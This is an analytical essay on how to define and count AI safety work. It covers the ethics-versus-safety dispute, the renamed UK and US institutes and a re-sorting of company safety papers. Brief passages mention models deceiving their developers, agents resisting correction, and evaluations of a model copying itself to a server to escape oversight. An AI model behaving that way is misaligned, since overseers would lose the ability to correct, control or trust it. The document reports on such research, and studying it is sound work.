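The same calculation can compare two invented projects that cost the same. One corrects a diagnostic model that misses a disease more often in one ethnic group. Without the project, the model will cause 500 deaths next year, and the project will prevent 40% of them, or 200. The other project works against an AI catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people. Its benefit is:

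expected lives saved = lives at stake × chance of catastrophe × fraction of that chance the project removes

If the chance of catastrophe next year is 1 in 1,000 and the project removes one ten-thousandth of it, the project saves an expected 800 lives (8 billion × 0.001 × 0.0001). Other assumptions give very different answers.

| Lives at stake | Chance of catastrophe | Fraction of that chance removed | Expected lives saved | Project that saves more |
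|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 800 | Catastrophe |
| 8 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 200 | Equal |
| 8 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 80 | Diagnosis |
| 8 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 80 | Diagnosis |
| 800 billion, with future people | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 8,000 | Catastrophe |

If only living people count, the result depends mostly on the fraction of the risk that the project removes. The chance of catastrophe has the same weight in the formula, but the fraction removed is even harder to estimate. A hospital can compare diagnoses before and after a correction, but nobody can observe how far a year's work on controlling AI agents lowered the chance of extinction. No experiment could distinguish a fraction of one ten-thousandth from one hundred-thousandth, although switching from one to the other reverses the ranking.

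The chance of catastrophe is uncertain too. Critch and Krueger can estimate the chance of natural extinction from a long record. Humanity has survived the past 100 centuries, so Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, gives 1 ÷ (100 + 2), or about 1%, for the next century. Advanced AI has no such record. For that, they cite a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers' opinions about the long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task. The median answer gave a 5% probability to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction.

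The last row of the table shows how irreversibility affects the calculation. Including 792 billion people who might otherwise live in the future multiplies the benefit by 100, enough to offset a hundredfold drop in either uncertain figure. Whether to include them is an ethical choice that measurement cannot settle.

### Methods, dilution and existing law

Catastrophic risks may also need different methods and evidence. Researchers can study bias in thousands of real decisions, but they have no past extinctions to examine, so they must reason about extinction from scenarios, laboratory tests and smaller accidents. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the safety tradition to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worried about machines far more intelligent than people. Their concerns led to research on giving AI systems the right goals, restraining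 harmful behaviour and inspecting the inner workings of models.

Published research partly supports the claim about methods. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a comparison of papers in AI ethics and AI safety, found some methods in only one field. Only the ethics papers discussed involving affected people in a system's design, or fairness to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. Two methods appeared only in the safety papers: reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and machine unlearning, which removes particular information from a trained model. The comparison also found overlaps in both risks and remedies.

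A method that appears in one literature may still be useful in the other. Unlearning, for example, could remove either a person's home address or a recipe for nerve gas from a model. The catastrophic risks also require different methods from one another. Testing whether a model can help make a virus takes biologists, while finding out whether it is deceiving its developer takes people who can analyse its behaviour and internal workings. If risks that require different methods had to have different names, the narrow category would have to be split too.

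Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, split the field by method, and their division matches neither the wide nor the narrow boundary. They compare AI to sending a message. A checksum, a short code computed from the message, reveals accidental damage, but an attacker who alters the message can compute a new one. Stopping the attacker takes a code made with a secret key. They therefore use "safety" for unintended harm and "security" for deliberate attacks. A biased medical system is a safety failure, while tricking a model into giving weapons instructions is mainly a security problem. At the invented developer, the 14 bias researchers would count as safety staff, but most of the 12 people working on biological weapons probably wouldn't.

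Critics who say the word "safety" has become too broad are more concerned with priorities. Yudkowsky told Albergotti that "having AIs not kill everyone" and getting banks' AI systems to make fair loans need different names, because it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute similarly said that people worried about deepfakes should say "deepfakes". Albergotti compares a broad AI safety remit to asking the US workplace safety agency to also handle discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions. An organisation responsible for everything may have trouble deciding what to do first, and a manager told only that "safety" needs more staff can't tell whether to hire a virologist or a fair-lending specialist.

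In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) warn that an "everything is a safety issue" approach could make the concept of safety meaningless in practice. But they measure the concept's expansion against traditional safety engineering, which focuses on health, property and the environment, and by that standard existential risk is also a recent addition. So people who worry about extinction can't easily claim that theirs is the original meaning and everyone else has diluted it. Fearnley and Habli also see a benefit in the broader term, because developers who use it have to specify which harms they mean.

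People can still set priorities within a broad category. Medicine covers both colds and cancer, and hospitals treat the most urgent patients first. A broad definition of safety causes trouble when someone publishes a single total for everything it covers. A company could then hire ten people to improve its image filters and report the same increase in safety staff as a rival that hired ten people to test whether its models could help someone build biological weapons.

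Existing law provides another reason to leave bias and privacy out of the definition. Discrimination law already covers biased hiring tools, and data-protection regulators can fine companies that misuse personal data. Customers will also complain about both. An extra researcher may therefore do more good working on catastrophic risk, where companies have fewer outside reasons to act and, as Matheny noted of extinction, no individual gains much from prevention.

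This is a fairly strong argument about where to put the next researcher, though it is weaker than it was before California, New York and Illinois passed laws on catastrophic risk. But it would exclude too much if used to define AI safety. If a law were enough to take a harm out of AI safety, those three states' laws would have begun to remove biological weapons from the field. Aviation has had regulators for decades, and people still call the regulators' work safety. Fearnley and colleagues even treat regulation as a reason to include a harm. They cite the UK's Online Safety Act of 2023, which defines harm as "physical or psychological", as a precedent for treating psychological harm as a safety matter.

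### Whether quality assurance counts

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition is hard to use for counting because it may include ordinary product work. The 20 people at the invented developer who reduce errors in a coding assistant prevent some harm, because bad code wastes customers' time and occasionally breaks something important. If all 20 qualify, the company's safety share rises from 20% to 30%, and much of the software industry's routine testing could qualify too.

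Harding and Kirk-Giannini anticipate the objection that their definition includes almost everything. They reply that plenty of research on values in AI isn't about reducing harm, such as work on whether an AI system's power over people is legitimate, on justice for people it has already harmed, or on helping people to flourish. These examples show that the definition excludes some research, but none of them resembles debugging.

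Harding and Kirk-Giannini's wording partly answers this, because a project must be "aimed at" reducing harm, and the coding team may only be aiming at a better product. But outsiders can't see aims, and a company could change its stated aim by rewriting a sentence in its annual report. Harding and Kirk-Giannini criticised the Catastrophic Conception because two similar sets of experiments could be classified differently under it, depending on how the researchers framed them. Under their own definition, two similar debugging teams could also be classified differently, depending on how each described its aim.

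A threshold of acceptable risk works better. Ibrahim Habli's *On the Meaning of AI Safety* defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Someone counting safety staff could apply this definition by including quality-assurance work only when the developer has identified who might be hurt and judged the risk too high to accept. Suppose 5 of the 20 people fix errors in code for medical devices, and the company has documented the danger to patients. The safety count would then be 45 people, or 22.5% of staff, instead of 60.

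The threshold also guards against "safetywashing", in which a company presents general improvements in a model's capabilities as progress on safety, as Fearnley and Habli explain. A more capable coding assistant usually makes fewer mistakes, so without a threshold a company could count much of its ordinary product development as safety work.

Deciding what counts as safety work takes judgement, because people disagree about which risks are acceptable and companies have an interest in the answer. A narrow boundary reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. For instance, ordinary computer security helps keep criminals from stealing a dangerous model, but few people would count everyone who installs software updates as working on catastrophic risk.

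### Meaning, priority and counting

Much of this debate confuses three questions that a person can answer separately: what the term should mean, which harms deserve priority, and what a count should include. A funder might accept the Safety Conception and still spend its whole budget on preventing pandemics, if it thought that would prevent the most harm. Fearnley and colleagues exclude discrimination from "safety" but don't treat it as unimportant. A researcher who thinks bias is the most urgent problem in AI could still count only work on biological weapons if a legislature had asked about those.

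The expected-harm calculation is only about which work should take priority. Even if preventing extinction were worth a thousand times more than correcting the diagnostic model, the correction could still be safety work. The claim that catastrophic risk distracts from present harms is also mainly about priority, so it can't settle the definition either. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument about what unifies the field does concern the meaning of "AI safety", but it gives someone counting safety work no reason to combine work on bias and work on weapons in one figure.

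A count needs categories that people can apply consistently and that answer the reader's question. The argument about methods matters here because a reader who wants to know whether a company can detect a deceptive model learns little from a total that includes its privacy lawyers. Existing law matters too, because if a court settlement requires a company to employ 10 of its 14 people working on bias, the total shows how much work the company does but is weak evidence of how much it would choose to do.

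A count also can't show whether a company has its priorities right. The invented developer has 14 people on bias and 12 on biological weapons, but it may consider biological weapons the greater danger and still need more people for bias testing, which has to cover many languages, groups and products. To judge the company's priorities, a reader would also need to know how much harm one more person on each team could prevent.

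## The dispute over who may use the label "AI safety"

People whose work counts as AI safety are more likely to get funding, meet ministers and help decide which tests AI models face. When the UK launched its AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind welcomed it. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute would test new models before their release and have priority access to a new supercomputer. Researchers whose subject fell outside its remit could expect few of these benefits.

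Two research communities contest the label "AI safety". The AI ethics community focuses on fairness, accountability, transparency and the harms that AI already causes. The other community usually calls its own field AI safety and worries mainly about loss of control and human extinction.

### The 2023 letters

The dispute became widely known through the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023. Its signatories, eventually more than 31,000, asked AI companies to pause for at least six months before training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. They worried about propaganda and lost jobs as well as "nonhuman minds" that might replace people. They also wanted watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm and public funding for "technical AI safety research".

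The letter's first footnote cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the risks of ever larger language models. Its listed authors, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected to the letter within days. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported that the four agreed with several of the recommendations, including watermarking, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them.

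The two groups disagreed more about who was responsible than about policy. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, attributes the harms to "people and corporations deploying automated systems". On this view, regulators should focus on companies' conduct, including exploitative labour practices, rather than on imagined digital minds. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter's priorities benefited the Future of Life Institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she added.

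In the week the letter made news, Fortune (2023) reported that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Google had all shrunk their "responsible AI" teams in recent months. The cuts came before the letter and during wider layoffs at these companies, but they help explain why ethics researchers reacted so sharply to a call for more money for another field.

### Gebru and Torres's critique

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later criticised the ideas behind the safety community, grouping seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to enhance people with technology, effective altruists try to do the most good with limited resources, and longtermists give great weight to the far future.

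In the summary of DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres argue that much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with very broad abilities, comes from Anglo-American eugenics. They also argue that discriminatory attitudes from that tradition persist in the AGI movement, and that people in it talk about "safety" to evade accountability for systems that harm marginalised groups.

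Gebru and Torres also argue, as Jaiswal (2025) summarises in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, that nobody can make a system safe if its uses are undefined, so developers should build systems with a clear purpose. This engineering argument doesn't depend on the history of eugenics, and it fits NIST's definition of "safe", which concerns a system operating under set conditions. If it is right, a frontier developer can't earn the "AI safety" label for a general-purpose model, however many testers it employs. A developer could answer that it can still test narrower claims, such as whether a model helps novices make nerve agents.

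Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that the acronym describes assumptions common in Silicon Valley, but objects that Torres treats people who hold one of these beliefs as holding them all. Torres and Gebru apply the label to both Yudkowsky, who wants an indefinite pause in AI research, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks delay causes deaths. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is factual, since people who expect AI to threaten human survival within 30 years will worry about it more than about climate change, whatever their philosophy.

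Brennan's reply is strong against the idea of a single ideology but weaker against the charge that companies use safety language to avoid accountability, because a company could do that whatever its founders believed. Testing that charge would require comparing what companies promise in the name of safety with what they do.

### The wide meaning and the fear of "woke AI"

By March 2024 the US government had adopted the wide meaning. Albergotti reported that the mandate of the new US AI Safety Institute ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. Companies were combining the subjects too. Google, for example, had moved 90% of an AI ethics group into its Trust and Safety team.

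A panel of the committee that advised the White House on AI discussed what "AI safety" should include. One attendee told Albergotti about a worry that the wider definition mixed political subjects, such as content moderation, with the much less political aim of preventing bioweapons, and that conservatives might then see all AI safety as "woke AI". Google's Gemini had recently depicted America's founding fathers as Black, and some advocates feared that such incidents would hurt the whole safety movement.

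Yudkowsky guessed that researchers on AI bias, most of whom he thought were scornful of extinction risk, were broadening the term to "kill anti-extinction efforts". Nelson, by contrast, accused other people of trying to narrow it.

The vagueness had some uses. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) describes safety as a "boundary object", a concept that lets groups work together without agreeing on its exact meaning. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for example, put civil rights, job disruption and biosecurity under one heading. His vice president, Kamala Harris, also took a broad view at the time of the Bletchley summit, when she described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes and asked, "is that not existential for her?"

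### The British institute changes its name

The UK government started with a wide remit. At the launch it promised that the AI Safety Institute would explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists four areas for early evaluations:

- "dual-use" capabilities, such as help with cybercrime or with biological and chemical science
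- societal impacts, including privacy harms, biased outputs and systemic discrimination
- the safety and security of systems, such as how easily people can break their safeguards
- loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its human operators

The same paper suggests research on ways to check training data for bias. However, the institute's remit covered only the most advanced AI. This may be why Nelson described the institute as an attempt to restrict safety to technical questions about future systems, although discrimination was on its list.

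Technology secretary Peter Kyle announced the new name, the AI Security Institute, on 14 February 2025. Ten days later he gave Parliament two accounts that don't quite match. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science and technology committee, Kyle (2025) repeated that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which sounds like a decision about its future. In a written statement the same day, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he presented the name as a better description of "the priorities they have always focussed on".

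Kyle also insisted that the institute's work "won't change", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said its focus had been on security "from the start". But Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, points out that the institute had also worked on societal risks and invited grant applications on them, including the risk of AI reinforcing social biases in transport or emergency services.

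The 2023 documents contradict any claim that bias was never part of the institute's job, but they don't show how much of the job it was. If only a handful of staff worked on bias, Kyle could drop the subject and still say, more or less truthfully, that the institute's work was unchanged. A breakdown of staff by subject, before and after February 2025, would show how much its work changed.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation that studies AI and society, told The Independent he was "deeply concerned" that the government had cut bias from the remit. He said it was unclear whether anyone still had a plan for those harms. Kyle partly answered this in his letter by assigning bias to his department's Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on remedies for discrimination, and to its work on AI assurance. He did not promise that either programme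 would test frontier models.

The AI Now Institute, an American non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, had a different objection. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, was worried about the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. AI companies were starting to supply frontier models for national security, and attackers could exploit weaknesses in the models or extract sensitive training data. She feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" would clear such systems before they were ready, and wanted evaluators who were independent of industry. She objected that the UK institute might do security badly, so it would be wrong to cite her as defending bias research.

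Meyer also thought the institute no longer appeared to be looking at AI "running amok", but Kyle's letter suggests otherwise. He cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report and wrote that risks might come from the models themselves and that the country must not ignore those risks. So on paper the institute kept loss of control and weapons in its remit, added a team on criminal misuse, and dropped bias.

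The AI Security Institute is now part of the Cabinet Office and describes its mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". That wording is broad enough for a later minister to return bias to the institute's remit without renaming it again.

### The American institute follows

In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It told the centre to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The department's examples did not include privacy or workforce skills, which had been in the mandate a year earlier.

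The advisory panel attendee's fear came partly true, since "safety" had become an awkward word for the new administration. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. It is less clear that the wide definition was to blame. According to Meyer, Vance's speech mostly warned against being too averse to risk, and someone who holds that view could dislike a narrow safety agenda just as much.

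In 2025 the British and American governments dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes but kept testing for weapons and cyberattacks. A count of government safety work based on institutes with "safety" in their names would therefore show a collapse that didn't happen. A search for the two institutes under their new names would show that both were still active, but would miss that bias testing had left the British institute's remit and was no longer a stated priority of the American one.

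### How separate the communities are

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured the split between safety and ethics researchers. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to remove papers that weren't about either subject, which left 6,442. A paper counted as "pure" safety if all its keywords came from the safety list, "pure" ethics if they all came from the ethics list, and "mixed" if they came from both. Mixed papers made up only 9.5% of the remaining set.

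The study then linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection. In 83.1% of links, both people belonged to the same community. The rate for each community was lower. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their links with other safety researchers, and ethics researchers had 68.2% of theirs with other ethics researchers.

The overall figure is higher than both because a link between the communities lowers each community's rate but counts only once in the total. For every 100 links between them, the two rates imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics:

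(277 + 214) ÷ (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1%

This sum leaves no room for a third group, so Roytburg and Miller must have either left out authors who had used keywords from both lists or assigned each of them to one side. These authors make up 51% of the 4,564 in the network, so the 83.1% figure may overstate how closed the two communities are.

The labelling method also creates some of the separation. Authors are labelled by the keywords in their papers, so two people who write a paper together both acquire its keywords. A fairness expert who joins a safety project becomes more likely to be labelled a safety researcher. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels among authors at random, and the real network was much more divided than the shuffled ones. But shuffling breaks the connection between people's labels and the papers they share, so it can't show how much of the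 division comes from that connection.

Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors from safety researchers to ethics researchers. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of these chains, and the top 5% were on 88.1%. With the 100 best-connected authors removed, the top 1% of those who remained were on none. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields is fragile.

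Their comparison with shuffled labels weakens that conclusion. The top 1% were still on 52.9% of the chains and the top 5% on 86.4%, and removing 100 authors again reduced the first figure to zero. Most of the dependence on a few people therefore comes from the shape of the network, in which some prolific authors connect everyone. The same dependence would exist between almost any two groups.

Their evidence on distance is a little stronger. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other, compared with 21.5% in the shuffled networks. But only 15.0% of pairs within ethics could, so ethics researchers were slightly farther from one another than from safety researchers.

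The keyword lists are also crude. In a trial on 225 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled in advance, the safety list wrongly matched 41.3% of the papers it should have rejected, and the ethics list 56%. The language model then removed most irrelevant papers, but the keywords still determined whether a paper counted as safety or ethics. "Explainability" is on the safety list and "transparency" on the ethics list, though researchers often use the two words for similar work. The safety list also includes "testing" and "validation", so its total does not measure research on catastrophic risk.

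Finally, co-authorship is only one kind of contact. A bias researcher may read and use safety papers for years without writing one with their authors.

### Whether catastrophic risk distracts from present harms

In 2023, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute said that a focus on hypothetical risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now" (quoted in the institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*). A *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* criticises, made a similar argument that year. The claim can mean that the public stops caring about present harms, or that institutions stop spending money and time on them. Researchers have tested the effect on the public far better than the effect on institutions.

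*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious those harms were.

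Headlines about extinction made participants think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe. The headlines did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harms, which participants in every group thought were more likely than existential ones. In the first experiment, the headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points on a five-point scale.

In the second experiment, however, the extinction headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the many hypotheses they tested, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, found no such effect. The title of their article therefore somewhat overstates the evidence, which shows no consistent distraction from immediate harms after people read a few headlines once.

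The experiments are also weak evidence about budgets. A person can worry more about extinction without worrying less about bias, but a company with 20 safety posts can't assign all 20 to both problems. Hoes and Gilardi did not study funding, hiring or officials' agendas. People who read alarming headlines every day for years may also respond differently from the participants. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of how people come to treat AI as human, likewise concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't settle whether institutions are distracted.

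Counts of developer safety effort could help close that gap if they separate work on social harms from work on catastrophic risks. Suppose the invented developer adds ten people to its work on controlling AI agents. Work on catastrophic risk has displaced work on a present harm if those people come from the bias team, but not if they come from the 160 people making models more capable. Someone would still need to find out why the company moved them, since a court ruling or a budget cut could also shrink a bias team.

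### Proposals for joining the communities

Some researchers had tried to connect present harms with existential risk before the 2023 letters. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argued that the political and social effects of existing AI could make other existential risks worse. The pause letter cites their paper in the same footnote as "Stochastic Parrots". In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute joined Encode Justice, a youth-led campaign group, in an open letter asking for three US policies to address both present and future harms.

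Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, want the field to include everyone who works on making AI safe. They warn that tying the label to existential risk may exclude researchers who approach safety from other directions, mislead the public about what the field does, and create resistance to safety measures among people who don't believe the predictions of extinction.

To show how varied the field already is, they searched two academic databases in November 2023 and added papers by following citations from 11 influential works. They reviewed 383 papers in full and sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The most common was "noise and outliers", which covers systems that fail when data are mislabelled or unusual. The rarest was "undesirable behavior", which includes agents that resist correction and the few papers directly about existential risk.

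Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search partly determined that result. It required some form of "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" picks up a lot of work on noisy data. They acknowledge that they left out most preprints and online forums, where researchers on catastrophic risk often publish first. So the review shows that a lot of ordinary engineering research is called safety research, but not what share of the field it makes up.

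Their inclusive conception would reunite ethics with catastrophic risk, and it would also bring in reliability engineering. Routine debugging might then count as safety work, as it might under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition. Including it may be a reasonable way to welcome engineers into the field, but it makes a single total of safety effort harder to interpret.

Roytburg and Miller focus on getting safety and ethics researchers to work together. They suggest conference tracks that require technical and social scientists to write papers jointly, with reviewers from both fields. They also want the two groups to share methods. Safety researchers' tools for inspecting a model's inner workings could help auditors find the source of a bias, and ethics researchers' experience of consulting affected people could help decide which values a model should follow.

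Their third proposal is a shared benchmark that would require a model both to resist attempts to break its safeguards and to treat different groups fairly. A developer that ran it would be doing both kinds of work in one test, so anyone counting the developer's tests would need to record the two results separately.

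## Sorting developers' work into the Report's three categories

Developers rarely label their work by the kind of harm it prevents, and a team name such as "Safeguards" or "Societal Impacts" isn't enough to identify it. The International AI Safety Report's three categories provide a common way to sort the work, whatever each company calls it. The categories don't specify how severe a harm must be, so the same sorted list can be used with either a wide or a narrow definition of AI safety.

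### The procedure

1. Choose one unit, such as a paper, a test or a full-time employee, and keep to it. A developer's report on a new model may describe dozens of tests, so it is one document but many tests.
2. Write the inclusion rules before searching: whose work counts, from which dates, on which subjects and from which places. It is safer to collect work on social harms as well, because a counter can remove it later but can't recover what nobody collected.
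3. Assign each item to malicious use, malfunction or systemic risk by asking whether the harm would come from someone's intent, a failure of the system or wide adoption. Some work needs a fourth label, "none of these", since Bengio and colleagues call their categories "not exhaustive or mutually exclusive".
4. Record severity in a separate column, as "catastrophic", "lesser" or "both".
5. Apply one written rule to every item that serves several categories.
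6. Ask a second person to sort a random sample without seeing the first person's answers, and publish how often the two agree.

The severity column lets readers switch between the narrow and wide definitions without sorting the items again. Suppose a list has 50 items, of which 15 address catastrophic harms, 30 address lesser harms and 5 address both. The catastrophic-risk-focused count is 20 and the harm-inclusive count is 50.

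Raw agreement between two people can look better than it is. Suppose each sorts the same 40 papers and puts 28 under malfunction, 10 under malicious use and 2 under systemic risk. They agree on 32 papers, or 80%. But someone who wrote "malfunction" beside every paper without reading any would match either of them 70% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for agreement by chance:

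kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is 0.70² + 0.25² + 0.05² = 0.555, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.555) ÷ (1 − 0.555), or about 0.55. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A kappa of 0.55 suggests that the written rules need work before anyone relies on the totals.

Even specialists with detailed guidance disagree fairly often. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists judged whether a model's replies to distressed users were desirable, and agreed 71–77% of the time. If they used the two answers about equally, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. Sorting papers is a different task, but their disagreement is a reason not to expect near-perfect agreement on the harder items.

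### Eighty papers from three companies

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. The newest is now more than two years old, so the dataset is historical. It is still useful for practice because its sorting rules are public and its groups are small enough to re-sort by hand.

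They counted papers on "safe AI development" that were on one of the companies' websites or whose first author listed one of the companies as an affiliation. They define safe AI development as developing systems unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. They don't specify how many deaths would count as "large-scale", but their definition is clearly close to the one focused on catastrophic risk.

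The researchers found papers by reading through the companies' websites and searching a preprint server for relevant words in titles. They then read each title and abstract, chose the single best fit among 11 research approaches, and used a language model to check their choices. Two approaches, multi-agent safety and control, had no papers. Multi-agent safety deals with interactions among AI systems, and control covers ways to keep a model from doing damage even if it is inclined to act against its developer's wishes.

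The first version of the study had 61 papers, and the corrected version has 80. Papers on human feedback rose from 21 to 31, or from 34% to 39% of the total. Interpretability gained two papers, but its share fell from 28% to 24%. The companies' research had not changed between versions, so shifts of a few percentage points in a dataset this small mean little.

The largest group, papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback, is also the most debatable as safety work. In this technique, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce more of the kind the raters prefer. This makes a chatbot less likely to explain how to commit a crime, but also much more useful to customers. Delaney and colleagues accept that there is no clear boundary between safety research and capabilities research. Leaving out human feedback as ordinary product development would reduce the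 count from 80 papers to 49.

### Re-sorting the papers under two rules

The study sorts research by technique, while the Report sorts risks by cause of harm, so a single approach can fit more than one of the Report's categories. Robustness research, for example, aims to keep a system working on inputs unlike those it learned from. A failure counts as a malfunction if the input is a stop sign of an unfamiliar shape, but as malicious use if the input is a prompt designed to extract instructions for a bioweapon.

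The table applies two rules to each approach as a whole. Under the main-purpose rule, an approach goes in the category that matches its central aim. Under the any-misuse rule, it goes in the malicious-use category if the study describes any way the approach makes it harder for users to cause deliberate harm.

| Approach | Papers | Main-purpose rule | Any-misuse rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 31 | Malfunction | Malicious use |
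| Interpretability | 19 | Malfunction | Malfunction |
| Robustness | 10 | Malfunction | Malicious use |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Malicious use | Malicious use |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Malfunction | Malfunction |
| Honest AI | 3 | Malfunction | Malfunction |
| Safety by design | 2 | Malfunction | Malfunction |
| Unlearning | 2 | Malicious use | Malicious use |
| Model organisms (models deliberately built to misbehave, for study) | 1 | Malfunction | Malfunction |

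The totals give a range for each category:

| Category | Main-purpose rule | Any-misuse rule | Range as a share of 80 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 11 | 52 | 14–65% |
| Malfunction | 69 | 28 | 35–86% |
| Systemic risk | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Depending on the sorting rule, either a seventh or almost two-thirds of these companies' safety papers concern misuse. Of the 41 papers that change category, 31 concern human feedback and 10 concern robustness. A reader who wants a firmer answer could start with the abstracts of those 41, since the other 39 papers stay in the same category under both rules.

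Counts could fall outside this range, because it comes from sorting every paper within an approach the same way. Safety evaluations include tests of whether a model can design weapons and whether it could copy itself to a new server and escape oversight. If some of the nine evaluation papers are only about escape, sorting paper by paper could bring the count for malicious use below 11.

The top of the range is also uncertain. Delaney and colleagues hope that interpretability will show when a model has dangerous capabilities, which could generously be counted as protection against misuse. Moving the 19 interpretability papers from malfunction to malicious use would raise malicious use to 71 and leave 9 under malfunction. It would also change how the companies compare, because Anthropic wrote 12 of the 17 interpretability papers in the study's first version. The any-misuse rule in the table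 keeps interpretability under malfunction because the study doesn't describe it as a way to stop a user who intends harm.

### Single labels, multiple labels and fractions

Both rules give each paper one label, so the counts add up to 80 and the category shares to 100%. But neither rule records a paper's second purpose. Under the main-purpose rule, for example, readers couldn't tell from the counts that robustness research also protects against attackers.

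With multiple labels, a paper counts once in every category it serves. Human feedback, robustness, safety evaluations and unlearning all serve two. Even unlearning might remove knowledge that would help a model plan against its supervisors, as well as knowledge that would help an attacker. These four approaches have 52 papers, and the other 28 papers serve malfunction alone:

malicious use = 52; malfunction = 52 + 28 = 80

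The 80 papers have 132 labels in total, and the shares are 65% and 100%. Each share is a reasonable measure of how much of the research bears on that kind of risk, but adding the shares makes no sense because some papers count toward both.

OpenAI's figures on distressed users have the same problem outside research papers. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These add up to 0.37%, but OpenAI notes in a footnote that some users showed more than one kind of sign. The share of users with at least one could be anywhere from 0.15%, if the groups overlapped as much as possible, to just under 0.37%.

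Fractional shares keep the total fixed without hiding the second purpose. A paper that serves two categories adds half to each:

malicious use = 52 × ½ = 26; malfunction = 28 + 26 = 54

The result is less precise than it looks, because nobody measured how the researchers divided their attention. If human feedback is 80% about malfunction and 20% about misuse, and the other shared approaches are still split in half, the count for malicious use falls from 26 to 16.7. Fractions make more sense for staff or money, where timesheets or budgets may show how to divide them.

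| Method | Malicious use | Malfunction | Systemic risk | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best fit, main-purpose rule | 11 | 69 | 0 | 80 |
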